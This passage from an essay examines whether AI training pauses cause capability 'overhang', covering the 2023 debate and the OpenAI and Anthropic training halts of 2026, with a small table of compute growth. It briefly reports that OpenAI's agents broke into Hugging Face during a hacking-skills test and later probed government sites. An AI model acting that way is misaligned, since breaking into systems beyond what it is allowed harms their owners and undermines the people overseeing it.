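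None of these reasons is overhang, but one participant in the comments said that a pause would create an overhang in the incentives to find more efficient methods. The participant argued that talented people had stayed out of the field because they could not match the leading laboratories' computing power. If governments stopped those laboratories from scaling up, many of these people might start looking for methods that need only a data centre small enough to hide. A critic asked why efficiency would become more profitable during a pause, since companies already had good reason to pursue it. Stein-Perlman had asked almost the same question in 2023. The participant's point about newcomers partly answers it, because their chances would improve even if the leaders' incentives stayed the same.

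Another commenter under *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* returned to the dispute over feedback, using the example of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. The commenter asked whether two to five years of experiments with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could have produced methods that would have prevented the break-in. The commenter thought a pause would give researchers useful time if the answer was yes, but saw little hope for controlling superintelligence, with or without a pause, if it was no. The commenter did not know the answer. Belrose would presumably reject the second conclusion, because she thought researchers could learn from each model in between.

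There is no documented change in how Belrose, Barnett, Manheim and Stein-Perlman viewed overhang after 2023. Their silence is weak evidence either way, and it would be wrong to conclude that any of them conceded the point when public attention moved to other objections.

### The training pauses of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning for the release of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

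OpenAI paused again in September, halting training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. These were conditional pauses as the 2023 debate used the term, but each company decided for itself when the condition was met.

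A calculation with the growth rates used in the 2023 argument suggests that such halts could not show whether capabilities jump when training resumes. The table shows how much a normal trend would add during a halt. The six-week row is an illustration, since Anthropic said only "several weeks".

| Length of halt | Cheaper chips, at Belrose's rate | Training compute, growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
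| Two weeks | about 1% | about 6% |
| Six weeks | about 3% | about 20% |

If OpenAI caught up completely after a two-week halt, its next training run would be about 6% larger than if it had resumed without catching up. The next system would arrive on time in Stein-Perlman's catch-up model and two weeks late in his delay model. Release dates move by more than two weeks for ordinary reasons, so to tell which model was right, outsiders would also need to know how large the runs were before and after the halt, and what the company would have done otherwise.

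GPT-6 Astra's release cannot be evidence of what OpenAI's largest training run produced after it resumed, because the model already existed. OpenAI had restricted Astra in August because of its possible hacking abilities. It began rolling the model out on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, six days after lifting the hold on the run, so somebody could easily mistake the release for a jump in capabilities.

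The halts were also narrow. Other companies kept working, so the most advanced models could still improve, and OpenAI kept its staff and data centres. Chipmakers had no reason to cancel factories over a few weeks. The halts therefore could not test Elmore's prediction that chip production would fall, or Belrose's prediction that a large stock of better hardware would build up.

OpenAI's pauses are better evidence of how a pause might begin and end than of how large a jump might follow. OpenAI stopped without waiting for a law or an agreement with its rivals, which many opponents of a pause had considered unrealistic. It then resumed its largest run and paused again within a month. Karnofsky had wanted a similar alternation of small advances and pauses in 2023, but with governments enforcing it. A halt of many months could test the size of a jump if the company disclosed the compute it used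 before and after.
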